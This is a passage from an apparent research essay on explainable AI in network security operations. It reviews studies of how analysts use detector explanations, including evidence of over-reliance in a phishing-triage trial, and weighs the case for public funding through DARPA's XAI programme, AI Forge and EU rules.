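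Researchers can measure liking and trust with questionnaires. They can measure understanding by asking the analyst to predict how the detector would have responded if the laptop had opened 50 connections instead of 212, then checking the prediction by running the detector on that input. To measure decisions, they need alerts whose true cause they already know. A rise in a trust score can be a bad result if the model isn't reliable enough to justify it.

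An experiment on whether explanations help has to compare analysts who have a model and its explanations with analysts who have only the model's verdicts, and also with the model alone. Suppose analysts judge 70 percent of alerts correctly on their own and 80 percent with the model and its explanations. If they would have reached 82 percent with just the verdicts, the explanations lowered their accuracy. The analysts are also making the model's results worse if it is right 90 percent of the time by itself.

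*ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of an assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, includes part of this comparison. The assistant alone classified 75.0 percent of alerts correctly, and participants without its help classified 65.4 percent correctly. When the assistant advised them once, they reached 86.5 percent and took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. With an iterative version that gave them extra features to analyse, their accuracy was 65.4 percent, the same as without help. The same people therefore did better or worse than the assistant depending on how it presented its help. Their average rating of the explanations stayed between 4.06 and 4.19 in all three conditions, so the ratings did not reflect the difference of 21 percentage points in accuracy.

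The participants were not analysts from security operations centres, and the test used only 12 alerts. No condition gave them the assistant's verdict without its explanation, so the gain may have come from the verdict.

### What people prefer

Most participants in a Brazilian study preferred text explanations to charts. In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) showed 38 people three explanations of a model that classifies network traffic. One consisted of SHAP and LIME charts. The other two were texts based on the same results, one by GPT-5 and one by GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that ran locally. Twenty-two participants liked GPT-5's text best, 13 preferred GPT-OSS-20B's and 3 preferred the charts.

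Only six participants described their knowledge of cybersecurity as advanced or specialist, and 15 called theirs basic. The charts were considered adequate for technical readers by 21 participants, compared with 19 for GPT-5's text and 23 for GPT-OSS-20B's. Nobody had to decide whether any traffic was an attack, so the study measures whether participants liked the explanations and found them easy to understand, not whether they understood them or made correct decisions.

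Freitas and colleagues also asked both language models to explain the classifier without the SHAP and LIME results. For the dataset later used with participants, both models overrated the "user agent", a field that identifies the sender's software, although SHAP gave it almost no importance. GPT-5 matched two of the top three features from SHAP and LIME, and GPT-OSS-20B matched one. The dataset has only six features, so three random picks would match 1.5 on average. Freitas and colleagues left these texts out of the user study because they were unfaithful. Including them would have been a more revealing test, because it could have shown whether participants noticed the errors or liked the texts just as much.

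Experienced practitioners also react well to explanations at first. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 of them, from front-line analysts to senior managers, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. The researchers asked about four kinds of explanation from the existing literature: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past examples, and the history of the file or address in question. Between 14 and 16 participants thought each kind would be helpful, but most were guessing, as only three to seven had encountered each kind at work.

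Ten participants wanted to use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to use them to understand the security event. A list of features helps more with checking the model. To understand an event, participants wanted to know who was attacking and why, whether the event resembled earlier ones, and what to do next. One participant wanted examples only from the last 90 to 120 days because attackers change their methods. Another wanted examples only from the analyst's own environment because those from elsewhere had confused people.

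Participants also worried that explanations could overload analysts, and that a wrong one could persuade them to dismiss a real attack. Most still considered correct classification a key obstacle to using machine learning, and their main complaint was false alarms. Mink and colleagues don't claim that 18 people represent the profession, so the interviews are better evidence of which needs exist than of how common those needs are.

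### An explanation tool that analysts hardly opened

People may approve of an explanation in an interview but ignore it at work. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues (2022) tested this with a working security team in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*. All five researchers worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The team's 11 analysts took turns handling incidents, with help from a model that classified PDFs and other files as malicious, benign or uncertain.

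The researchers installed a tool that used TreeSHAP to show the ten features that most influenced the model's verdict in a bar chart, with red bars for features that pointed towards malicious and green bars for those that pointed towards benign. An older explanation display already existed, so the study compares two ways of showing explanations rather than testing explanations against no explanation.

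To avoid interrupting the analysts, the researchers recorded their clicks and page views for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The model raised 2,834 alerts in that time. Analysts promoted 17 of these to "events" for closer investigation, and the researchers studied those 17. Analysts opened the old explanation for two of nine events and the new one for two of eight. The researchers also sent all 11 analysts a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, and one replied.

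Some of the reasons for low use were practical. The model's verdict appeared in the main incident system, but the explanation was in a collapsible menu in another program. The researchers held a one-day training course, but some analysts missed it and gave that as their reason for not using the tool.

These analysts also rarely asked why a detector had reached its verdict, which is what the tool explained. Their job was to decide whether a file was malicious, and they could examine the file itself or use data views that earlier analysts had helped to design. Several detectors often gave contradictory verdicts on the same file, so working out one detector's reasons was a slow way to decide. The analysts also seemed to trust the model already. They agreed with it on 15 of the 16 events for which it gave a definite verdict, and nobody opened the explanation for the event on which they disagreed.

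Nyre-Yu and colleagues' data cannot establish their conclusion that the tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions. They recorded whether analysts agreed with the model, not whether the analysts were right, and the analysts opened only four explanations, which is too few to judge accuracy. The average time to close an event with an opened explanation rose from 85 to 724 minutes, but each average covers only two events, and one event stayed open for almost a day. The finding that analysts rarely used the tool is much more reliable, though it comes from one team. *More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2024) also describes challenges in fitting explanations into the work of cybersecurity analysts at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

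The people who maintained the model were more interested. Nyre-Yu and colleagues interviewed three of them, whose work included finding wrong predictions and choosing new training examples. All three noticed that the tool did not show the model's confidence. They also asked for definitions of obscure feature names, such as "pdf text keyword view", and to see the part of the file that had triggered each feature. The tool showed only ten of several hundred features, so they wanted one total for all the features that pointed towards a malicious file and another for those that pointed towards a benign one.

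According to the interviews, the main maintainer trusted the analysts' verdicts more than the model's, but the analysts tended to agree with the model. If the maintainer uses the analysts' verdicts to label new training examples, the model may partly be learning from its own answers.

### Correct alarms with harmless causes

Feature lists also don't help with many false alarms because the missing information is outside the detector. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, five of them in the UK. The 99 percent in the title is one analyst's estimate. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms.

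Many of these alarms were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detected what it was built to detect, but the cause was legitimate. One customer sold drop tables, a kind of furniture. Every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that an attacker can use to delete data. In another case, analysts investigated a surge of network test messages that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desk could not explain the messages.

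The laptop with the inventory tool is also a benign trigger. To recognise such cases, the interviewees relied on their knowledge of the network, the customer's business and recent changes, and they complained when customers or colleagues did not share this information.

Alahmadi and colleagues propose explainability as one of five requirements for alarms, which should also be reliable, analytical, contextual and transferable. Only two of their 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the complaints are mostly about hand-written rules. Mink and colleagues also found that practitioners do not always consider rules easier to interpret, especially when somebody else wrote them. Replacing a black box with readable rules would therefore leave much of the analysts' difficulty unresolved.

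### An experiment with four formats

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured decisions directly. In the experiment, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts with the help of AI recommendations, four alerts for each of four explanation formats. One format showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave two or three sentences of reasons. A third gave a counterfactual, sometimes with sliders to try out other values. A fourth, hybrid format showed the confidence bar first and the reasons on request.

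| | Confidence | Text | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Participants changed their first verdict | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Text was the fastest format but was less accurate than the counterfactual and hybrid formats. Counterfactuals required the most effort. The 4-point gap between the hybrid and counterfactual formats, about four of the 96 verdicts per format, was not statistically significant.

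No participant saw the recommendations without an explanation, and Rajhans does not report how often the recommendations were correct. The experiment can therefore rank the four formats, but it cannot show whether any of them is better than no explanation or whether participants made better decisions than the AI. The score that Rajhans calls "trust calibration" comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A score of 77.9 means that participants trusted the system more, which is good only if its recommendations were correct.

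The paper's recommendations also conflict with its findings. Rajhans suggests text as the main format for junior analysts, although novices tended to accept the text uncritically. Other reasons for caution are that Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and that the paper's reference list contains errors. The finding that counterfactuals improve accuracy is promising, but it needs to be replicated independently with more analysts.

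### A randomised trial with 167 analysts

Microsoft ran a much larger experiment on its own AI agent, which sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails, and their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. The "blind" group of 59 saw the emails that the agent had classified as malicious first, but did not know this. The "aware" group of 56 saw the emails in the same order as the blind group, along with the agent's verdicts, brief reasons for them and an estimate of its accuracy. Comparing the blind group with the other two separates the effect of sorting the emails from the effect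 of seeing the agent's output.

In normal use, the product closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono simulated this by combining the analysts' answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others. In this simulation, the aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. About 83 percent of the gain came from not having to review unflagged emails, and 17 percent from seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. The contribution of the reasons alone must be smaller, but the trial cannot measure it because no group saw verdicts without reasons.

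Analysts with the agent also had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for the control group, but the agent alone scored 1.00 because it made no mistakes on the original emails. Bono also simulated a less accurate agent, which caught 80 percent of malicious emails and was right about 80 percent of those it flagged. That agent would have an F1 score of 0.80 on its own, but analysts using it scored 0.77. They removed some of its false alarms, so 88 percent of the remaining alarms were correct, but they also dismissed some real attacks and caught only 70 percent of malicious emails. The agent alone therefore had a higher F1 score than analysts using it in both cases, which the paper's emphasised comparison with unaided analysts does not show.

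### Accepting wrong verdicts

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong verdict when one would otherwise have judged correctly. To test for it, Bono and the other researchers deliberately gave some emails the wrong verdict. For a malicious email that imitated a message from Microsoft 365, for example, they borrowed the agent's reasons for clearing a genuine Microsoft 365 message and made sure that those reasons did not obviously contradict the malicious email. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged.

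| Email | Analysts who judged it correctly, with verdicts and reasons | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 54% | 83% |

When the agent had wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46 percent of the analysts who saw its verdict and reasons missed the attack, compared with 17 percent of the control group. The differences for emails that the agent flagged, rightly or wrongly, were not statistically significant. The analysts still checked emails that the agent flagged, but they were much more willing to accept its verdict that an email was safe.

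Participants had good reason to accept the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them that 95 percent of these verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they received. Of every 20 emails the agent cleared, 19 were harmless and one was malicious. Seeing the agent's output led to about four more correct answers on the harmless emails (19 × 0.21) and 0.29 more missed attacks. That trade is worthwhile unless a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the trial, a correct answer on a malicious email earned only four times as many points as one on a harmless email, so accepting the agent's verdict made sense. On a real network, one successful phishing email could easily do more harm than 14 unnecessary checks. Average accuracy would not reveal this problem, because it rises even as analysts miss more attacks.

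Bono concludes that analysts should not review cleared emails at all, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. Skipping the review saves a lot of time but removes the remaining chance of catching the agent's mistakes. If employees report 1,000 emails and 118 are malicious, roughly the rate in Bono's sample, an agent that catches 80 percent of the malicious ones misses about 24. Analysts who caught 54 percent of those would find 13. At 1.8 minutes per email, reviewing the 882 cleared emails would take about 26 hours, or two hours for each attack found. (The paper gives the times in seconds, but they match the total for a batch of 25 only if they are minutes.) Whether two hours is too long depends on how much damage a missed attack would do.

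The analysts saw verdicts and reasons together, so the verdict alone may have caused the over-reliance. An earlier Sandia experiment on spam detection, summarised by Nyre-Yu and colleagues, gives some support to this. The participants, who included people other than security analysts, often agreed with the model regardless of the explanation, and the number of features shown made no significant difference. Either way, a plausible explanation did not stop Bono's analysts from relying on a wrong verdict.

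### Designs that might reduce over-reliance

Rajhans recommends showing evidence against the verdict as well as for it, and saying when the input is unlike the model's training data. For the laptop, the product could add that it detected no contact with a known malicious address, or that the training data contained no inventory tools. A participant in Mink and colleagues' study wanted users to acknowledge that the machine can be wrong. Such a general warning is probably less effective than specific counter-evidence, because it is the same for every alert and people learn to ignore it.

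A product can also prompt analysts for their own verdict before showing the model's. Rajhans recorded participants' first judgments before they read the explanation, but only to count how often they changed their minds. Collecting a verdict first for every alert would take too long, but a team could do so only when a mistake would be serious. Counterfactuals with sliders have a similar purpose, since the analyst has to test the model's reasoning instead of just reading it.

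Neither Rajhans nor Bono tested whether any of these designs reduces over-reliance. A security operations centre could test them with Bono's method, by adding a few known attacks with false "harmless" verdicts to the queue and counting how many its analysts catch. The attacks would have to be inactive copies, and the team would have to remove them from its records afterwards.

Such a test should also run throughout a shift. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in an analyst's decisions as

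ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the share of alerts that the analyst classifies correctly after t hours of work. Bono's analysts took less than an hour to judge their emails, and Rajhans's participants spent about five minutes on their alerts. Neither experiment shows how people use explanations in the seventh hour, after hundreds of false alarms, when accepting the model's verdict is most tempting.

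### What makes an explanation usable

A typical feature list for the accounts laptop would read "connection rate 0.40, distinct destinations 0.30". Given what practitioners ask for, a more usable explanation might be: "Between 12:00 and 12:01, this laptop sent TCP connection requests to port 445 on 180 machines, and most got no answer. The inventory server did the same on Tuesday. Check whether IT has installed the inventory tool on this laptop."

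The first sentence describes the raw evidence, which the product should link to so that the analyst can check it. The model maintainers at Sandia's test site wanted such links for files, because analysts had to open another program to find out what had triggered a feature. The sentence also uses protocol terms. An analyst can search the logs for port 445, which Windows uses for file sharing, but not for a contribution of 0.40. Smith, Bays and colleagues chose cybersecurity for a Sandia report on explanations because its data is not intuitive, so a reader can't judge a list of features at a glance as they might a highlighted photograph. However, protocol detail overwhelmed some of the analysts who tested PAIEL.

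The comparison with Tuesday requires access to the analyst's other tools. The product would have to search past alerts, the device list and the record of recent changes, then show the result in the incident system where the analyst already works. This part of the explanation describes the network rather than the model, so it can't show whether the explanation is faithful to the model. The product should label it separately, or the analyst may assume that the detector considered Tuesday's scan.

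The last sentence gives a next step. Some of Mink and colleagues' participants wanted to know which addresses and ports to block, but one warned that specific advice is risky when it is wrong. Another said that a tool's advice could conflict with his team's playbooks, the approved instructions for responding to each kind of incident. It is safer for the product to suggest a check that distinguishes between the likely causes and to link to the playbook for the response. If the suggestion is wrong, the analyst wastes a few minutes calling the IT department, whereas a mistaken block could disconnect the laptop that runs tomorrow's payroll.

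## The case for public funding, and the case against

A security operations centre that tested its analysts with false verdicts, as Bono did, would pay for the whole experiment, although every other customer of the same product could use the result. Economists call this a market failure, meaning that private buyers and sellers, each acting sensibly, pay for less of something than would be worth having. The argument for public funding of explainable AI applies this idea to network products:

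1. Networks that serve the public, such as those of hospitals and water companies, depend on products that their operators cannot inspect.
2. The vendors gain little from letting independent researchers examine those products.
3. Buyers cannot tell a faithful explanation from one that only sounds right, so they don't pay more for it.
4. Better methods, test data and trials help everyone, including organisations that paid nothing.
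5. Private money therefore pays for too little of this research, and governments should make up the difference.

### How well the premises hold

Dependence on black-box products is real, but its extent is unclear. Crichton and colleagues report that infrastructure providers have used such products for years, yet only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' 2022 survey used tools based on machine learning. Adoption has probably grown since, but a government that wanted to spend in proportion to the problem would first have to find out how many of these products are in use.

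Vendors have reasons to avoid scrutiny. An outside test may reveal that a product relies on a shortcut, and publishing what a detector measures may help attackers. But a vendor with a good product also has a reason to prove it. Microsoft paid for the largest trial with security analysts described here and published the over-reliance it found, and researchers at Google developed integrated gradients and made the method freely available. Vendors seldom pay for comparisons that could embarrass them, though. Microsoft's trial, for example, did not test whether the agent's reasons were useful.

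The premise about buyers has the best evidence. Participants in the ContextBuddy study rated its explanations almost equally whether they judged 65 or 87 percent of alerts correctly. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show how buyers' inability to judge quality can drive good products off the market. Suppose half of all detectors have faithful explanations, worth $20,000 a year to a buyer, and the other half have merely plausible ones, worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $10,000 a year extra for either. If faithful explanations cost the vendor $12,000 a year per customer, the vendor loses at least $2,000 a year on each customer and has no reason to offer them.

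Large buyers can avoid this problem more easily than small ones. A bank can demand query access in its contract and hire someone to use it, but a small hospital usually can't.

The claim that everyone benefits is true of only some research. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and its result is worth $5,000 to each of 1,000 organisations. The result is worth $5 million in total, but no single organisation would pay more than $5,000 for it. A shared set of realistic test traffic would also benefit many organisations without being worth its full cost to any one of them, and flaws in the existing public datasets have already misled several research teams. By contrast, a study of how one vendor should display its own alerts mainly benefits that vendor, which should pay for it.

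Even if all this is correct, a market failure shows only that more research would be worthwhile if it works. It doesn't show that a grant is the best remedy. A government could instead require vendors to give buyers query access, or refuse to buy products whose makers had not published a comparison with a simpler model. Either rule would put the cost on vendors and, through prices, on their customers. But such rules need tests already shown to be reliable, and nobody has much reason to fund the development of those tests alone.

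### What DARPA's Explainable AI programme bought

The US government has already funded this research on a large scale. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it for four years from 2017. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective written partly by people who managed the programme, so it is not an independent evaluation.

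The aim was to help end users understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively. Eleven teams built explainable systems. Another team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed what psychologists know about explanation and worked out how to measure it, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. Some teams altered neural networks to learn features a person could name, some built interpretable models, and others approximated a black box from outside, as LIME does. The teams worked on problems in data analysis and autonomous systems, not network defence.

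DARPA made user studies part of the work, which was unusual at the time. About 12,700 people took part. Researchers supervised roughly 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 did the experiments on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions over systems that did not. Explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and an explanation that took too much effort to read could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases.

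That last finding seems to conflict with Bono's trial, in which analysts who saw wrong verdicts with reasons missed more attacks. The results may differ because a picture showing that a model relied on the wrong object reveals the mistake, whereas Bono had chosen reasons that did not obviously contradict the email. If so, the benefit depends on whether the explanation shows the evidence the model used, which a fluent paragraph often fails to do.

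Gunning and colleagues conclude that no single kind of explanation suits every user. They also report that training a model to explain itself can improve its accuracy, contrary to the common belief that explainability and accuracy conflict. The programme produced a public software toolkit as well as the studies.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without DARPA. LIME came out a year before the teams started and SHAP in the programme's first months, so the two methods that dominate network security did not come from it. The user studies are a better argument for public funding, because a company or a university department would have had little reason to run so many. But most participants were members of the public doing short tasks, and researchers still have to test whether the results hold for an analyst with 1,099 alerts to clear.

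### A European list and an American memo

Two later documents suggest what governments might fund next. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Research* (Ntalampiras, Misuraca and Rossel, 2023) identifies research needs for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as proposals for future funding calls. It lists explainable AI among the open issues and defines it as a system built so that an operator can trace any prediction back to the data, scenarios and assumptions behind it. This requires more than a feature attribution, which doesn't show where the training data came from.

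Explainability is not, however, one of the five needs they put forward for funding:

- test beds for studying how machine-learning security tools perform
- AI tools that search for weaknesses in a system before attackers find them
- standard ways to assess privacy and confidentiality
- training for practitioners with real-world scenarios
- an observatory for AI and cybersecurity threats

The list is unranked, so it does not show that ENISA considers explanations less important than an observatory. Meeting some of the listed needs would also help explanation research indirectly. Ntalampiras and colleagues note that researchers mostly pursue the best accuracy in simulated environments, which usually doesn't reflect performance under real conditions. They want test beds that account for computing time and real-time operation, and they list standard datasets and a standard evaluation framework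 as research gaps. A good test bed could also show whether a tool like the Bristol prototype identifies the right sensor.

The report states that practitioners need a "rock-solid" belief in the AI model, coupled with rapid escalation to human analysts, to avoid wasting time on false alarms. This now looks risky, because training that strengthened practitioners' belief in the model could worsen the over-reliance that Bono found.

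*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by a policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, gives interpretability a much higher priority. It makes three recommendations to the US government. First, the government should name interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy the results. Second, federal agencies should sign joint research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to attack AI systems, find weaknesses and study the causes. Third, agencies buying AI for high-stakes uses should prefer systems that people can understand, for instance by adding the risk of an opaque system to its price when they compare bids.

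The memo's case rests on timing. AI companies expect to need five to ten years to understand the insides of their models reliably, while some forecasters expected human-level general AI as early as 2027. Governments would then have to choose between using powerful systems they do not understand and falling behind. The argument and the memo's examples, such as language models that reveal memorised secrets, concern the most advanced AI systems. The argument has little bearing on a random forest that scores network flows, because nobody expects such a detector to reach human-level abilities and its makers could replace it with something simpler today.

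The procurement proposal would reach network products soonest, since governments buy many of them, but it is also the hardest to carry out. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that it requires a ranking of systems by interpretability, that such a ranking is currently difficult to define and that standard metrics may be premature. A bad metric would do damage; Kumar and Thing's ranking, for instance, would favour the flawed VPN classifier. An agency could avoid the problem for now by making access a condition of purchase instead of scoring interpretability, since it can easily verify whether a vendor lets customers submit test inputs.

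### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for a technology programme in AI interpretability, AI control (keeping a system within its operators' intentions) and adversarial robustness (keeping it working under deliberate attack). DARPA was to lead the programme, together with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing.

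The result is AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and NSF announced on 1 June 2026, after a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes the 15 research challenges published that day, five in each area. DARPA and NSF plan to revise the challenges every six months.

The roadmap, also titled DARPA's *AI Forge*, briefly makes the market-failure argument. It argues that national security needs AI that works in life-or-death situations and meets strict certification standards, but that companies neglect the problems this raises because they have no immediate commercial payoff, "leaving them underfunded and under-explored". The roadmap gives no spending figures to support this. NSF makes the same case in its own announcement and treats as a hypothesis the programme's main premise that such research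 will speed up adoption by industry and government.

The interpretability challenges vary widely in how much they could help the buyer of a network product.

| Challenge | What DARPA wants | Use for network products |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Methods that show which internal mechanisms cause a decision and predict how they behave under stress | For vendors, who have internal access |
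| Black-box analysis of long failures | Ways to trace a failure to its cause after many steps, without internal access | For buyers, if they can query the product or keep good records |
| Automated explanation | Explanations for different users, with continuous checks on whether they are true | For products that write a paragraph with each alert |
| Agents | Tracing an AI agent's goals, plans, use of tools and memory | For assistants that investigate alerts themselves |
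| Scientific discovery | Evaluating AI research that surpasses human expertise | Hardly any |

Black-box analysis comes closest to a buyer's situation. An intrusion detector that updates its profile of normal traffic every day might slowly learn to treat an intruder's activity as normal. If it then missed an attack, LIME and SHAP couldn't help, because there would be no single decision to explain. A method that traced the change back to the week it began would be useful, even if its developers had designed it for a language model.

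In its challenge on automated explanation, DARPA warns that automation may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust them too much, so it wants the checks to run continuously. The same danger exists in security operations centres.

AI Forge is meant to make advanced AI fit for military and intelligence work, and none of its challenges mentions intrusion detection. A project could meet all the programme's goals without making any existing network product easier to understand, so supporters of explainable security tools should not count the whole budget as money for such tools.

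### The size and progress of AI Forge

That budget is $40 million, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission*, which draws on a Pentagon press release of 8 October 2026. The release, as reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, does not give the period the money covers or each agency's share.

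*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project. At $1.5 million each, $40 million would pay for at most 26 projects, before any administrative costs. If a third concerned interpretability, there would be eight or nine. The programme lists computing separately, so teams do not have to pay for it out of these sums.

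Universities responded quickly, and DARPA received nearly 130 replies to its request for information. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the forum through which universities apply. By late August the forum had 129 participating institutions but no active projects, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the forum's website. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first call had closed by then and that the organisers had not yet published the schedule for the next one. DARPA's programme page still mentioned no awards in late October, so it is too early to judge AI Forge by its results.

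By its rules, projects should release their work under permissive open-source licences so that anyone can use it. This fits the argument for public funding well, since public money is meant to pay for things that benefit people who did not pay for them.

The eligibility rules suit it less well. GovSignals lists national laboratories and other federally funded research centres as ineligible, even as partners of a university. That rules out Sandia and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, two of the few places where researchers have studied explanations with working security analysts. A university could still find analysts elsewhere, perhaps through US Cyber Command, one of the programme's government sponsors.

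At the end of the 12 months, each team demonstrates its results to the council that selected it. A demonstration can show that a tool works on the cases its makers chose, but not whether it helps people make better decisions. To find that out, the council would have to ask for a trial when it awards the money.

### European money and the AI Act

The EU also pays for research on AI in security, though little of it seems to be specifically about explanation. In 2022 ENISA reviewed 44 projects, programmes and initiatives on AI and cybersecurity, mostly with EU funding from 2014 to 2027. Ntalampiras and colleagues report that the majority focused on machine learning. They consider whether this is because the market values machine learning most or because public funders are neglecting other kinds of AI. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, offered about €90 million in its 2025 cybersecurity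 call, including about €40 million for uses of generative AI in cybersecurity. None of the call's topics was mainly about explaining detectors. A project on generative AI could include explanations, but it might equally produce more unverified text for analysts to read.

Laws that required vendors to explain their products could reduce the need for public funding. Article 13 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This duty applies to a network product only if the product counts as high-risk.

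The most relevant category in the Act covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, which guides the interpretation of this category, excludes components intended to be used solely for cybersecurity. An ordinary intrusion detector, malware detector or alert-ranking tool therefore falls outside the category, even if it protects a critical network such as a water company's.

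Products with two purposes are harder to classify. A system like the Bristol prototype might look for both falsified sensor readings and broken pumps. Its purpose would then not be solely cybersecurity, and the duty might apply if its failure could endanger the plant or people. The duty could also apply to a model that controls traffic on critical digital infrastructure. Vendors may respond by describing their products solely as cybersecurity tools.

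These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the category that contains critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

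The Act's other transparency rules add little. Under Article 50, the maker of a chat assistant must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This doesn't help an analyst find out why the assistant labelled the laptop infected. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but leaves out the critical-infrastructure category. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, names intrusion detection systems and requires secure design and the repair of vulnerabilities, but it doesn't require products to give reasons for alerts.

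European law will therefore not close the gap for most network products. Supporters of funding can use this as an argument for grants. Someone who prefers rules to grants could reply that giving buyers of security products a right of query access would be cheaper.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

The field's record is a serious argument against more funding. Since 2016, researchers have produced LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, DeepAID, CADE, xNIDS, Trustee, HiFi-XAI and many other methods. Most were published with a test in which they beat older methods, but hardly any with evidence that they helped an analyst make a better decision. A new grant that pays for another method and another removal test will probably produce one more method without that evidence.

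This argument concerns what to fund, and the market-failure case for public funding still holds. Academic researchers get credit for new methods but little for finding that an existing one goes unused, and vendors do not want to find that out either. Trials are scarce because of the same market failure. A public funder could pay for trials of existing explainers and refuse to fund new ones until those trials are done.

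In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to a different branch of the research. They argue that mechanistic interpretability has produced little despite years of effort and talent. Large neural networks, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, are complex systems like the weather or a brain, and there may be no accurate account of their inner workings short enough for a person to follow. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from a model's overall behaviour than from its smallest parts, and study the broad patterns in which it represents ideas.

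The Federation of American Scientists mentions their scepticism and accepts that a safety strategy needs much besides interpretability, including evaluations and control measures. Its main reply is that research never guarantees results, but the possible reward justifies the cost. That reply is weak on its own because it would justify almost any research with a large enough possible reward.

There is a better answer to this objection for network products. Compressing a detector with 39 features, like Tolay's, is a far smaller task than compressing a large language model, and Jacobs and colleagues found real faults using Trustee's small trees. The objection does apply fully to the language models that now write explanations in security products. More recently, Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability tools did not help to predict such models' behaviour, which also supports the objection.

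Other critics accept that network security deserves public money but would spend it on something else, such as better detection. In the base-rate example, research that halved the false alarms would save about 83 of the analysts' 183 hours. To save as much time, explanations would have to cut more than four and a half minutes from the work on every alert. They might do so for alerts like the one about the inventory tool, but nobody has measured such a saving in a working team.

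Testing is another candidate. Jacobs and colleagues generated new Heartbleed attacks and found that the random forest missed them. Anyone with the attack tool and query access could have done the same without an explanation. The explanation helped by suggesting which property of the attacks to vary, which matters because nobody can test every variation. It is better to treat explanations and tests as parts of one procedure, so a grant for either should probably include some of the other.

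Provable security would eliminate some attacks. Heartbleed worked because a program returned more of its memory than it should have. Mathematical proof, or a programming language that prevents such errors, can rule that fault out, so no detector is needed for it. But a proof covers only the property someone has written down and the software they have checked. It can't cover a forged email that persuades an employee to give away a password, or the old equipment that many plants will keep using for decades.

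Funding interpretable design would follow Rudin's advice. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes one current example, a five-year, $7.5 million project that the US Department of Defense is funding at Rutgers, the University of Maryland and three other universities. The team wants to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning so that a system can show how it reached a conclusion. The researchers will test their software on autonomous systems and emergency response, not on network traffic. For intrusion detection, a cheaper first step would be to compare the best interpretable model with the best black box, on traffic without shortcuts and at the same number of false alarms. Vendors have no reason to publish that comparison. If the interpretable model did equally well, much of the other research would become unnecessary.

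### What a fundable project would have to measure

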